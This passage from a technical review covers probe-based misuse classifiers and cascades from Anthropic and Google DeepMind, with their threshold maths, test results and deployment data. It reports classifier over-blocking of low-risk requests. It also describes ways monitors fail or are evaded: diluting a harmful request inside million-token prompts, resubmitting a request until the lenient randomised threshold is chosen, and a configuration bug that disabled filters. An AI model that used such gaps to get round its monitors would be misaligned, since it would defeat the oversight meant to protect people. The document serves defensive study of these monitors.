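Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss at one position, and the sums start at the sixteenth token so that every average covers a full window. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position. Anthropic used τ = 1.

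Suppose, for example, that a harmful exchange has 1,000 positions of innocent opening, where the smoothed logit is −4, and then 50 harmful positions, where it is +3. These scores are correct at every position, but equal weights give a loss of 3.83, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. The softmax weights give the opening less than 2% of the total weight and reduce the loss to 0.12, so the opening's scores can stay low with almost no penalty.

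The softmax weights also increase the penalty for false alarms on harmless exchanges. If 16 of 1,050 positions wrongly reach a logit of +3 and the rest stay at −4, equal weights give a loss of only 0.06 because the many correct positions lower the average. Softmax weights give those 16 positions 94% of the total weight, which raises the loss to 2.88. The larger penalty suits deployment, where a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer however harmless the other tokens look. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because a confident −4 early in a harmful exchange would outweigh the +3 where the harm occurs.

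The method also has to find the harmful passage without labels showing where it is. If no part of a harmful exchange scores higher than the rest at first, the weights are equal and training raises all the scores. As one passage's scores rise above the others, that passage gets more of the weight and the rest of the exchange matters less.

McKenzie's group used softmax weights to combine a conversation's token scores into one prediction, whereas Anthropic uses them only during training. In deployment, the probe replaces the 16-token window with the moving average that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried in 2025. Anthropic never trained with the moving average, since the window already worked well.

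Anthropic labeled the probe's training data with probabilities from a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data gave similar results. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe. Recomputing activations during training was faster than saving and reloading them, and each fresh set could train several versions of the probe at once.

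### What the ablations found

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had sought dangerous information. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the monitor never raised an alarm. This measure overstates how well all the monitors perform, because an alarm near the end of an answer counts as a successful defence even when the user has already received most of it.

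The probe let through fewer attacks than the small language model used as the first stage of the previous cascade, and nearly matched the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

The researchers then tested the probe without the averaging, the weighted loss, or both. It let through the most attacks with neither. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or much longer ones. The combination also beat two alternatives from the original Constitutional Classifiers work. The first uses the running maximum, which is the highest probability so far, as the prediction for the whole exchange. This suits a system in which one alarm is decisive, but it can make the probe hard to train because only the highest-scoring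 token influences training. The second starts with ordinary token predictions and gradually shifts to the running maximum.

The probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 did better than those that read fewer, and let through about 1.4% of attacks. If the 1.4% refers to all 7,000 exchanges, roughly 100 attacks succeeded, and many of them may be variations by the same people. A difference of one or two tenths of a percentage point between the better designs could then be due to chance.

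### Why the pair is stronger than either monitor

The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by averaging the logits of the probe and the language model than by leaving the verdict to the language model alone. The probe combined with the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two language models in the same way brought only a modest improvement and required more compute.

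The difference comes from how often the monitors are wrong about the same exchanges. Suppose each monitor's score is the right answer plus a random error, and the errors of both have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging the monitors halves the variance if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if they always err together (ρ = 1).

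Even a partial reduction in the correlation between two monitors' errors matters a great deal at low false positive rates. For example, two equally good monitors might have normally distributed errors and score harmful exchanges on average four standard deviations above harmless ones. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, either monitor alone misses about 18% of the harmful ones. Averaging their scores reduces the misses only to 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but to 6% if the correlation is 0.5.

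The monitors in Anthropic's study need not follow this model, but the measurements support the same conclusion. The relatively low agreement between the probe's and the text classifier's rankings of attacks is only indirect evidence, since good monitors' rankings will also agree on which attacks are blatant. The improvement in detection is stronger evidence, although Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which tends to exaggerate the gain. For the probe and Haiku 4.5, however, equal weights were nearly as good, so this choice could have exaggerated the gain only slightly.

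The production system uses this rule for escalated exchanges:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final logit is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, so the classifier outweighs the probe. A milder classifier score of −2 would not have been enough, since the total would still be slightly positive, at 0.2. Because the weights apply to logits rather than probabilities, a monitor whose logits are spread more widely has more influence than its weight suggests.

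### A month of production traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe, which read Sonnet 4.5's own activations, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

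Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Since some of the refused queries may have been real attempts at misuse, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the system would flag 500. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 100 of those flags would be correct. The trial could not measure the miss rate, so the paper relies on attacks by people, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

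Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals compared with the original 2025 system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The fall is 32% compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues obtained from their own version of that design. Refusals rose by more than a third compared with the cascade of two language models, and the main gain over that cascade was lower compute use.

### A hundredfold saving or a fortyfold one

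The paper reports two large savings in compute, which measure different things. One comes from an experiment on stored exchanges about weapons, where a cascade of the probe and Haiku 4.5 caught more attacks than running Haiku 4.5 on every exchange, with a hundredth of the compute. Because the probe uses almost no compute, only about 1% of the exchanges included in the compute total must have reached Haiku 4.5.

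The fortyfold figure compares the production system's compute, 3.5, with the old exchange classifier's, 150, which gives a factor of 43. Part of this saving comes from replacing the older Haiku and its software. Compared with running the same Haiku 4.5 classifier on all production traffic, the saving depends only on the escalation rate, and at 5.5% it is a factor of 18. This is the figure to compare with the hundredfold one, since both use the same classifier as their baseline.

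The share of traffic sent to the second stage was more than five times as large in production as in the experiment. Anthropic may have chosen a more cautious threshold because the production system had to withstand real attackers, or ordinary traffic may contain more borderline requests than the stored data. In either case, the escalation rate on stored data was a poor predictor of how much compute the production system would need. Anthropic estimates that the system would add only about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The same classifier would add a larger percentage for a model that takes less compute to run.

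### The classifiers on Anthropic's 2026 models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions. Anthropic kept the existing weapons classifiers on Fable 5 and added new ones for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) and for building frontier language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that the cybersecurity safeguard follows the January design. A probe screens all traffic, a language model reviews the conversations the probe flags, and the decision combines both verdicts.

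Unlike answering a question about weapons, carrying out a cyberattack often takes a model many steps of running commands and reading the results. Anthropic weighted the training data towards such long tasks and repeatedly added attacks that its automated attackers had generated. In one test, the model had to develop exploits for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns in runs that could last 300. The attempts were undisguised, so the 99% detection rate does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. An agent can also do useful work for an attacker in the turns before the first flag.

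Anthropic also changed what happens when a request is flagged. In its own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes automatically to the latest Claude Opus model, which is less capable, and the user is notified. Requests from developers who connect to the model directly are blocked unless the developer has set up a fallback. An innocent app user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which let Anthropic set the classifiers to flag requests much more broadly than before. Anthropic calls the extra strictness a safety margin and says it is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For example, the cybersecurity classifiers block a large fraction of requests that Anthropic itself considers low-risk, to let fewer dangerous ones through.

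The January refusal rate of 0.05% of queries does not show how often these classifiers intervene. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's announcement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, so up to 5% could involve one. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can include many queries and the new classifiers cover more subjects, but they suggest that users encountered the safeguards far more often with Fable 5.

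The effect was strongest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch so that it could release the model sooner. It replaced that classifier in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. The reduction came from redrawing the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, which tuning a cascade cannot do. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

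Anthropic has since added a check that runs after each answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction asking the model that has just replied to briefly assess the conversation's safety and assign a priority for human review. The model has already processed the conversation, so this takes little extra computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations it missed. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for refusing answers, but Anthropic uses the self-assessment as an additional layer of detection. Since June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods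 had missed.

These error rates apply only to traffic that reaches the monitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging of flagged traffic, so the logs did not reveal the problem. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors and staff had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Cunningham and colleagues had warned in the January paper's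 notes on deployment that a bug in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak.

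## Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade for Gemini

In January 2026, the same month Anthropic described its two-stage classifier, Google DeepMind published a cascade whose probe can flag a request without consulting a language model. Kramár and colleagues built it to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it doesn't read the model's answers. Gemini's deployed probes draw on this work, but the researchers don't specify whether those probes run in a cascade. They report no escalation or refusal rate from live traffic, so all the evidence comes from test collections.

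### How a long prompt hides a short request

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. Training on texts that long takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 short examples and tested them on long ones. They made long attacks by adding public code repositories before a harmful request, after it or on both sides. The harmless test prompts, built the same way from ordinary coding questions, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

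A linear probe that averages its token scores missed 99.13% of the long attacks. Averaging dilutes a harmful passage even in a text of 5,000 tokens, and a 100-token request barely changes the average in a text of 900,000 tokens.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight heavily, but it had a miss rate of 87.88%. Each token's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its attention score, and the weights add up to 1 over the whole prompt. If harmful tokens score 5 points higher than the rest, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, 100 such tokens receive 94% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, they receive only 1.6%, because the other 899,900 tokens have a much larger combined weight. Short training examples do little to train the probe to produce a larger gap in scores.

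Using the highest score avoids the dilution. The MultiMax probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network. Ten heads, which are vectors that respond to different patterns, then score each token in the prompt, and the probe adds up each head's highest score. The probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts.

The false alarms come from the length of the prompts. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. A threshold tuned on short prompts doesn't account for this. MultiMax's ten maxima can also come from ten unrelated places, so they may add up to an alarm even though no single passage resembles an attack.

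For most of their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that combines averaging with a maximum. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens:

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

Here v_j is token j's harm score, α_j is its attention weight, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. The prompt's score is the highest v̄_t. Tokens outside the window don't affect v̄_t, so the rest of a long prompt can't dilute the score of a harmful passage. A single high-scoring token has to outweigh the other nine in its window to cause a false alarm.

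| Monitor | Long attacks missed, % | Harmless long prompts flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Selected probe | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.41 | 0.2 |
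| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06 | 0.7 |

Nearly all the percentages for attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. If the set was that size, the selected probe missed 7 attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14. This difference could be due to chance, but the gap between the selected probe and the two averaging probes is too large to be.

Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the design, but it took 22 times as much compute. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After trying about 2,500 probe designs, AlphaEvolve had found the maximum-per-head idea independently, and its final design performed about as well as the selected probe. All of these probes need few resources to run on long texts. The selected probe, for example,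 stores only the values for the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far.

An outside test supports the case against averaging. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) hid passages of personal information in documents of about 2,000 tokens. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a probe that averaged the activations first got 72% right. The two probes read different layers, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment shows that MultiMax can locate a short passage, but it doesn't test MultiMax on texts longer than its training data, because both probes trained on documents of the same length as the test documents.

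Dilution also affects language models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) inserted unsafe passages into Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers built on language models on the resulting texts. The share detected fell from 76% in texts of 256 words to 25% in texts of about 33,000. When they filled texts of the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length.

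Their most effective remedy was to split a text into segments of at most 512 words and flag the whole text if the classifier flagged any segment. Like a maximum over tokens, this gives a long text more chances of a false alarm. The method still raised six classifiers' average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, from 65 to 82 when the segment size was adjusted to the length of the text. A cascade needs a second stage that can handle long prompts, because a model like Flash-Lite would clear many attacks that the probe had found.

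### Flagging without a second opinion

The cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂:

- At or below τ₁, it clears the prompt.
- Between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides.
- At or above τ₂, it flags the prompt immediately.

Anthropic's probe can only clear an exchange or escalate it. The earlier example illustrates the difference. Of a million exchanges, 100 were harmful, and the first stage escalated 95 of those along with 49,995 harmless ones. Suppose 60 of the escalated harmful exchanges and 200 of the escalated harmless ones score above a new upper threshold. As before, the language model flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

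| | Escalation only | With an upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| False alarms | 500 | 698 |
| Language model runs | 50,090 | 49,830 |

The upper threshold catches six harmful exchanges that the language model would have cleared, but it also refuses 198 more innocent users, because exchanges that score above it get no second check after the probe. It hardly changes the cost, since few exchanges score high enough to skip the language model when harm is rare. Almost all of the saving comes from the lower threshold.

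The upper threshold avoids more escalations when the test data contains many attacks. Kramár and colleagues' test data contains about 20,500 attacks and 34,000 harmless prompts from ordinary use. The share of this data that the cascade escalates is therefore a poor estimate of the share it would escalate in live traffic, as was also true of Anthropic's system.

### How much each mistake counts

Choosing thresholds requires a way to compare false alarms with misses. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted error:

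E = (50 × F_ordinary + 2 × F_similar + 5 × M) / 57

F_ordinary is the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, F_similar is the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and M is the miss rate. The published totals match this formula if each term is an average over the test collections of that kind. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 16.9% of the similar ones, and misses 11.5% of attacks, including jailbreak attempts. Its weighted error is therefore (25 + 34 + 57.5) / 57, or about 2.04%. The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe raises fewer false alarms on security questions but more on ordinary traffic, and it misses more attacks.

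The weights apply to rates, so they don't mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one miss. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate means 9,999 more wrongful refusals per million exchanges. In the formula, that carries the same weight as a rise of ten points in the miss rate, which means 10 more missed attacks. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 wrongful refusals.

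The choice of weights also affects which monitor has the lower weighted error. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the thresholds chosen with the original weight let through too many attacks. The selected probe had a lower weighted error than Flash when the weight was 1 (0.88% versus 1.32%), but a higher one when it was 5.

### Finding the thresholds

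The simplest method starts from the threshold t that the probe would use alone and escalates every prompt whose score falls in the band from t − δ to t + δ. Widening the band sends more prompts to the language model. The band must extend equally far on both sides of t, even though wrongly clearing a prompt and wrongly flagging one are not equally serious.

Kramár and colleagues therefore let the two thresholds vary separately. Their algorithm, which came largely from Gemini 3.0 Pro Deep Think and other language models, sorts labelled prompts by probe score and starts by sending all of them to the language model monitor. Raising the lower threshold or lowering the upper one past a prompt saves one call to that monitor and changes the total error by a known amount, since the correct answer and both monitors' classifications are on record. The algorithm repeatedly takes whichever step adds the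 least error per call saved, and a step may cover several prompts if that adds less error per call. This produces a list of threshold pairs, ordered from the most calls to the fewest.

An operator whose budget falls between two pairs on the list can choose between them at random for each prompt. Suppose that pair A escalates 2% of prompts with a weighted error of 2.4%, and pair B escalates 10% with an error of 1.8%. The operator can afford to escalate 5%. Using B for a random 37.5% of prompts and A for the rest gives

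escalated: 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%

error: 0.625 × 2.4% + 0.375 × 1.8% = 2.175%

If the best single pair that escalates 5% has an error of 2.3%, mixing A and B is better. Random choice is useful only for meeting a budget, because its error is the average of the two pairs' errors, which is never below the smaller one. It also creates a security problem, since an attacker can resubmit a request until the more lenient pair is chosen.

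### The price of an escalation

A more general rule for spending a limited budget underlies these methods. For a prompt x, let e₁(x) be the expected loss if the probe decides and e₂(x) the expected loss if the language model decides. Both losses weight each kind of mistake by its seriousness. Let k(x) be the cost of running the language model on x. Escalating x to the language model reduces the expected loss by e₁(x) − e₂(x).

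To get the largest total reduction, the operator should rank prompts by their reduction per unit of cost, (e₁ − e₂)/k, and escalate from the top until the money runs out. If λ is the ratio at which it runs out, the rule is

escalate x if e₁(x) − e₂(x) > λ × k(x)

No other selection with the same total cost can do better, because it would have to replace prompts that bring a reduction of more than λ per unit of cost with prompts that bring less. The cutoff λ rises as the budget shrinks. If several prompts are exactly at the cutoff and the budget covers only some of them, the operator can choose among them at random.

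In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved this rule for the case where every escalation costs the same. If the second stage also never makes a mistake (e₂ = 0), the rule becomes the one in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which escalates whenever escalation costs less than the expected cost of an error.

The rule gives two thresholds when the second stage makes mistakes. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed attack has a loss of 1,000, and p is the probability that a prompt is harmful, given the probe's score. Clearing the prompt has an expected loss of 1,000p, flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and the probe's decision is whichever has the smaller loss. If the language model misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, whatever the probe's score, using it has an expected loss of 100p + 0.01(1 − p).

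| Probability of harm | Loss if the probe decides | Loss if the language model decides | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.010 (clears) | 0.011 | −0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 (clears) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 (either) | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.99 (flags) | 1.01 | −0.02 |

Even if escalation were free, it would be worthwhile only when p was between about 0.0011% and 0.98%. Below that range, the language model's false alarms outweigh the few attacks it would find, and above it, the attacks it would miss outweigh the innocent prompts it would correctly clear. If each escalation costs 0.1 units, the range narrows to between 0.012% and 0.88%. A symmetric band cannot reproduce this change, because the lower limit rises elevenfold while the upper limit falls by only about a tenth.

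The rule depends on the errors of both stages, but the probe's score mainly reflects the probe's own uncertainty. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that escalating the least certain cases can waste money when the second model is good at only some kinds of input. For instance, a 500-token prompt and a 900,000-token prompt may have the same probe score. Flash-Lite would probably help with the short one and might well miss an attack in the long one, but a rule based only on the score treats them alike. A learned rule could also use length. Kramár and colleagues preferred thresholds because they work with any existing probe and need no further training.

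### Beating the language model alone

The best cascade relied on the selected probe alone for most prompts and sent about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its weighted error was lower than the 2.04% that Flash achieved when run on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if every call to Flash cost the same, escalating 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as escalating all of them. The cost could fall to a fiftieth if the escalated prompts cost only a quarter as much as the average, which could happen in a dataset that mixes short questions with million-token prompts. An appendix to the paper gives the escalated share as about 3%, which would bring the cost closer to a fiftieth.

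A cascade can outperform its second stage alone if the probe is more accurate than the language model on the prompts the probe does not pass on. The following numbers are invented, but their totals are close to the measured errors of the selected probe and Flash. For simplicity, every mistake counts equally.

| | Prompts | Probe's mistakes | Language model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe confident | 920 | 10 | 14 |
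| Probe uncertain | 80 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 26 | 20 |

The cascade uses the probe's classifications in the first row and the language model's in the second, so it makes 10 + 6 = 16 mistakes. Sending the language model more prompts would add mistakes. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that error rose again once the cascade escalated more than the optimal share of prompts.

They also report that the cascade missed fewer attacks than Flash alone. This is possible because the upper threshold lets the probe flag attacks that Flash would have cleared.

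Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger and more expensive than Flash, but it was a worse second stage at every budget. It raised fewer false alarms but missed about 19% of attacks on average, compared with 11.5% for Flash. In a discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Joshua Engels, one of the study's authors, still recommends language models over probes for most classification tasks, and lists efficiency first among the reasons to use a probe instead.

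The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy improvement. Most of the error bars in the comparison overlap. For Flash, the paper's method gives 2.04% ± roughly 0.35 percentage points, and more than half of the variance comes from six false alarms among 812 long harmless prompts. Because ordinary traffic is weighted so heavily, each further false alarm in that group would add about 0.05 points to the total.

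The probe's error bars instead measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions from different random starting points and again kept the best. For the cascade, they combined the two kinds of uncertainty using a formula that treats the cascade's error as 92% of the probe's plus 8% of Flash's. This formula gives an error of 2.59%, worse than Flash alone, because it assumes the cascade escalates prompts at random. It ignores the benefit of choosing which prompts to escalate, so the cascade's error bars are only a rough guide.

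Kramár and colleagues also compared threshold settings on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, the amount of escalation. But the setting at the lowest point on a noisy curve tends to look better than it would on new prompts, and the cascade's lead over Flash is small enough for that to matter.

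## Intermediate stages that reuse the monitored model's own computation

In the cascades built by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, text that a probe scores as suspicious goes to a language model, which reads it from the beginning and uses about 10,000 times as much compute as the probe. An intermediate stage can use much less compute than a second language model if it starts from what the monitored model has already computed, as the retrained final layers did in Anthropic's 2025 study. Truncated polynomial classifiers do this by extending the linear probe's formula, and sparse-feature probes do it by translating activations into features that people can read. Self-assessment prompts the monitored model to judge the conversation it has just had.

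Polynomial classifiers and sparse-feature probes need only the activations that the model already produces while it reads and answers. *AERIC* (2026) calls such a monitor "same-pass". Self-assessment requires running the model for extra tokens, so it uses far more compute than the other two, though less than most separate classifiers.

### Adding products to a linear probe

In a linear probe, each number in the activation has a fixed influence on the logit, whatever the other numbers are. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, let the influence of one number depend on others by adding products of two or more numbers to the formula:

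P_n(z) = b + w·z + Σ_{k=2…n} Σ_{r=1…64} λ_{k,r} × (u_{k,r}·z)^k

Here z is the average activation over all the prompt's tokens at one layer, and b + w·z is a linear probe. Each u is another set of weights, one for each number in z, and λ scales the power of the weighted sum. Raising the sum to a power produces products of the numbers in z. For example, (ax₁ + bx₂)² contains the term 2ab × x₁x₂, which is large only when both x₁ and x₂ are large.

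Using powers keeps the classifier small. On Gemma 3 27B, a separate weight for every pair of numbers would need 29 million weights, and one for every triple would need 155 billion. With 64 sets of weights for each power, the polynomial up to the fifth power has about 1.4 million weights.

The researchers train the classifier one power at a time. They first fit the linear probe and freeze it. They then train the second-order term to reduce the cross-entropy loss of the combined score, freeze that term too, and go on to the third. Each partial sum has therefore been optimised as a classifier. When they trained all the terms together, only the complete sum was reliable, and the partial sums often classified badly.

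An operator can fix the number of terms in advance or let it depend on the prompt. If it depends on the prompt, the classifier converts its running total into a probability after each term and stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Suppose τ is 10% and the linear probe gives a prompt a logit of 0.8, or 69%. The second-order term adds −1.5, lowering the probability to 33%, so the classifier continues. The third-order term adds −1.9, lowering the probability to 7%, and the classifier clears the prompt. If the linear probe had given a logit of 3, or 95%, the classifier would have stopped there. Because the thresholds are symmetric, this rule gives wrongful flags and missed attacks equal weight.

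### What the extra terms achieve

Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled prompts, and tested on another 1,700. Many of the training prompts were written to get around safeguards. They report F1 scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms. The small neural networks in this comparison have about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Monitored model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial, five terms |
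|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The gain over a linear probe ranges from almost nothing to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, differences of this size could partly be due to chance. Some categories improved by more than the average. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points for requests about individuals' private information and for social stereotypes. But every probe in the table scored between 95 and 99 on prompts held back from the training collection and roughly ten points lower on the separate test set, and the extra terms recover only a small part of that loss.

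The polynomial did relatively better on datasets it had not been trained on. In ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 82% of the toxic prompts and flagged 8% of the rest, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe. On text that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation, it caught 90% of the harmful examples, compared with 85% for the linear probe, but both classifiers flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of the false positives to differences in labelling standards. For example, a request for bikini wallpapers is labelled as acceptable in ToxicChat, but a probe trained on WildGuardMix flags it. Whatever the cause, false positive rates like these would be acceptable in a first stage that passes flagged inputs to a further check, but too high for one that refuses them outright.

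With early stopping, the classifier usually matched the full polynomial while using few more weights per prompt than the linear probe. The saving matters little, because all five terms together take about 2.8 million operations per prompt, while averaging the activations of a 2,000-token prompt takes about 11 million. An operator might as well evaluate every term every time, except that later terms sometimes made the results slightly worse.

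Averaging activations over the whole prompt is the bigger problem. Google DeepMind's probes that did this missed nearly all attacks hidden in very long texts, and raising the averaged activation to the fifth power does not recover the diluted signal. The formula could instead be applied to each token or to a short window, though Oldfield and colleagues did not test this. Applying it to each token would take 2.8 million operations per token, adding only 1/18,000 to Gemma's own computation.

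The paper also presents the polynomial as easier to interpret than a neural network, because one can calculate exactly how much each pair of activation entries contributed to the score. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the first two orders gave a logit of 18.11. The most influential pairs, such as entries 4,830 and 2,483, contributed about 0.005 each, or roughly 0.03% of the total, so the exact breakdown is of no practical use to a reviewer.

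### Translating activations into features

Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret because a model typically spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation using many more features than the activation has entries, with only a few features active on any token. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as promotional offers or legal terms. The public website Neuronpedia publishes machine-written descriptions of features, which make it possible to explain in words the decisions of a classifier trained on them.

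Translating activations into features takes much more computation and memory than running a probe. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, an encoder with 16,384 features needs 59 million multiplications per token at a single layer and about 113 MiB of memory. Memory matters because the same chip has to hold the stored computations of every conversation in progress. Despite the extra computation, probes on the features are not consistently more accurate than probes on raw activations.

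*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces computation by computing only the features that a classifier uses. Each feature is a weighted sum of the activation compared with a threshold, so it can be computed without the other 16,383. To choose these features, the system runs about a thousand labelled examples through the model and records three yes-or-no facts for each feature at each of the 42 layers: whether it was active on the last token, on any token, and on at least two tokens. The system ranks the resulting two million or so possible inputs by how much more often they are true of one class than of the other, and keeps the top few.

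It then combines these inputs into a logical rule using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two). One method for finding the rule searches directly for short formulas, another trains a network of adjustable gates, and a third uses chip-design software to convert an ordinary trained classifier into a circuit, then prunes it. The direct search gave the most accurate rules on average. With a limit of five gates, its rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. Raising the limit to ten added only 0.28 percentage points of accuracy.

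Over 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, GateWatch's five-gate rules averaged 80.49% accuracy, 1.17 percentage points below a classifier reading all 16,384 features. Each rule took up 26 KiB, 99.98% less than the full-feature classifier. That baseline makes the saving look larger, because the full-feature classifier relies on only 265 features on average. Keeping only those would need about 1.8 MiB, which is 71 times as much as a GateWatch rule instead of 4,380 times.

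The accuracy comparison also favours GateWatch because its rules could use every layer and every token, while the full readout used only the last token at layer 20. Restricted to that same input, the rules averaged 74.02%, 7.64 points below the full readout. Adding the other layers raised the average to 78.54%, and adding the other tokens accounted for the rest of the gain. The extra layers and tokens therefore make up for most of the accuracy the rules lose by being small.

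A plain logistic regression on raw activations did better than either, reaching 83.76% with 113 KiB and no autoencoder. It is the better choice for an operator who wants only accuracy with little memory and computation. The argument for the Boolean rules is that a person can read them in full. They did not improve accuracy over simpler ways of combining features. When Spanioli and David trained conventional classifiers on the features their rules had selected, accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point.

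One rule for deciding whether a passage answers a question is short and completely explicit, but it is hard to say why it works. Its inputs include features that Neuronpedia describes as representing crisis and emergency terminology, phrases indicating social awareness, and punctuation. The researchers acknowledge that these descriptions can be vague or wrong, and they have not tested whether reviewers make better decisions with such rules than with a linear probe's largest weights.

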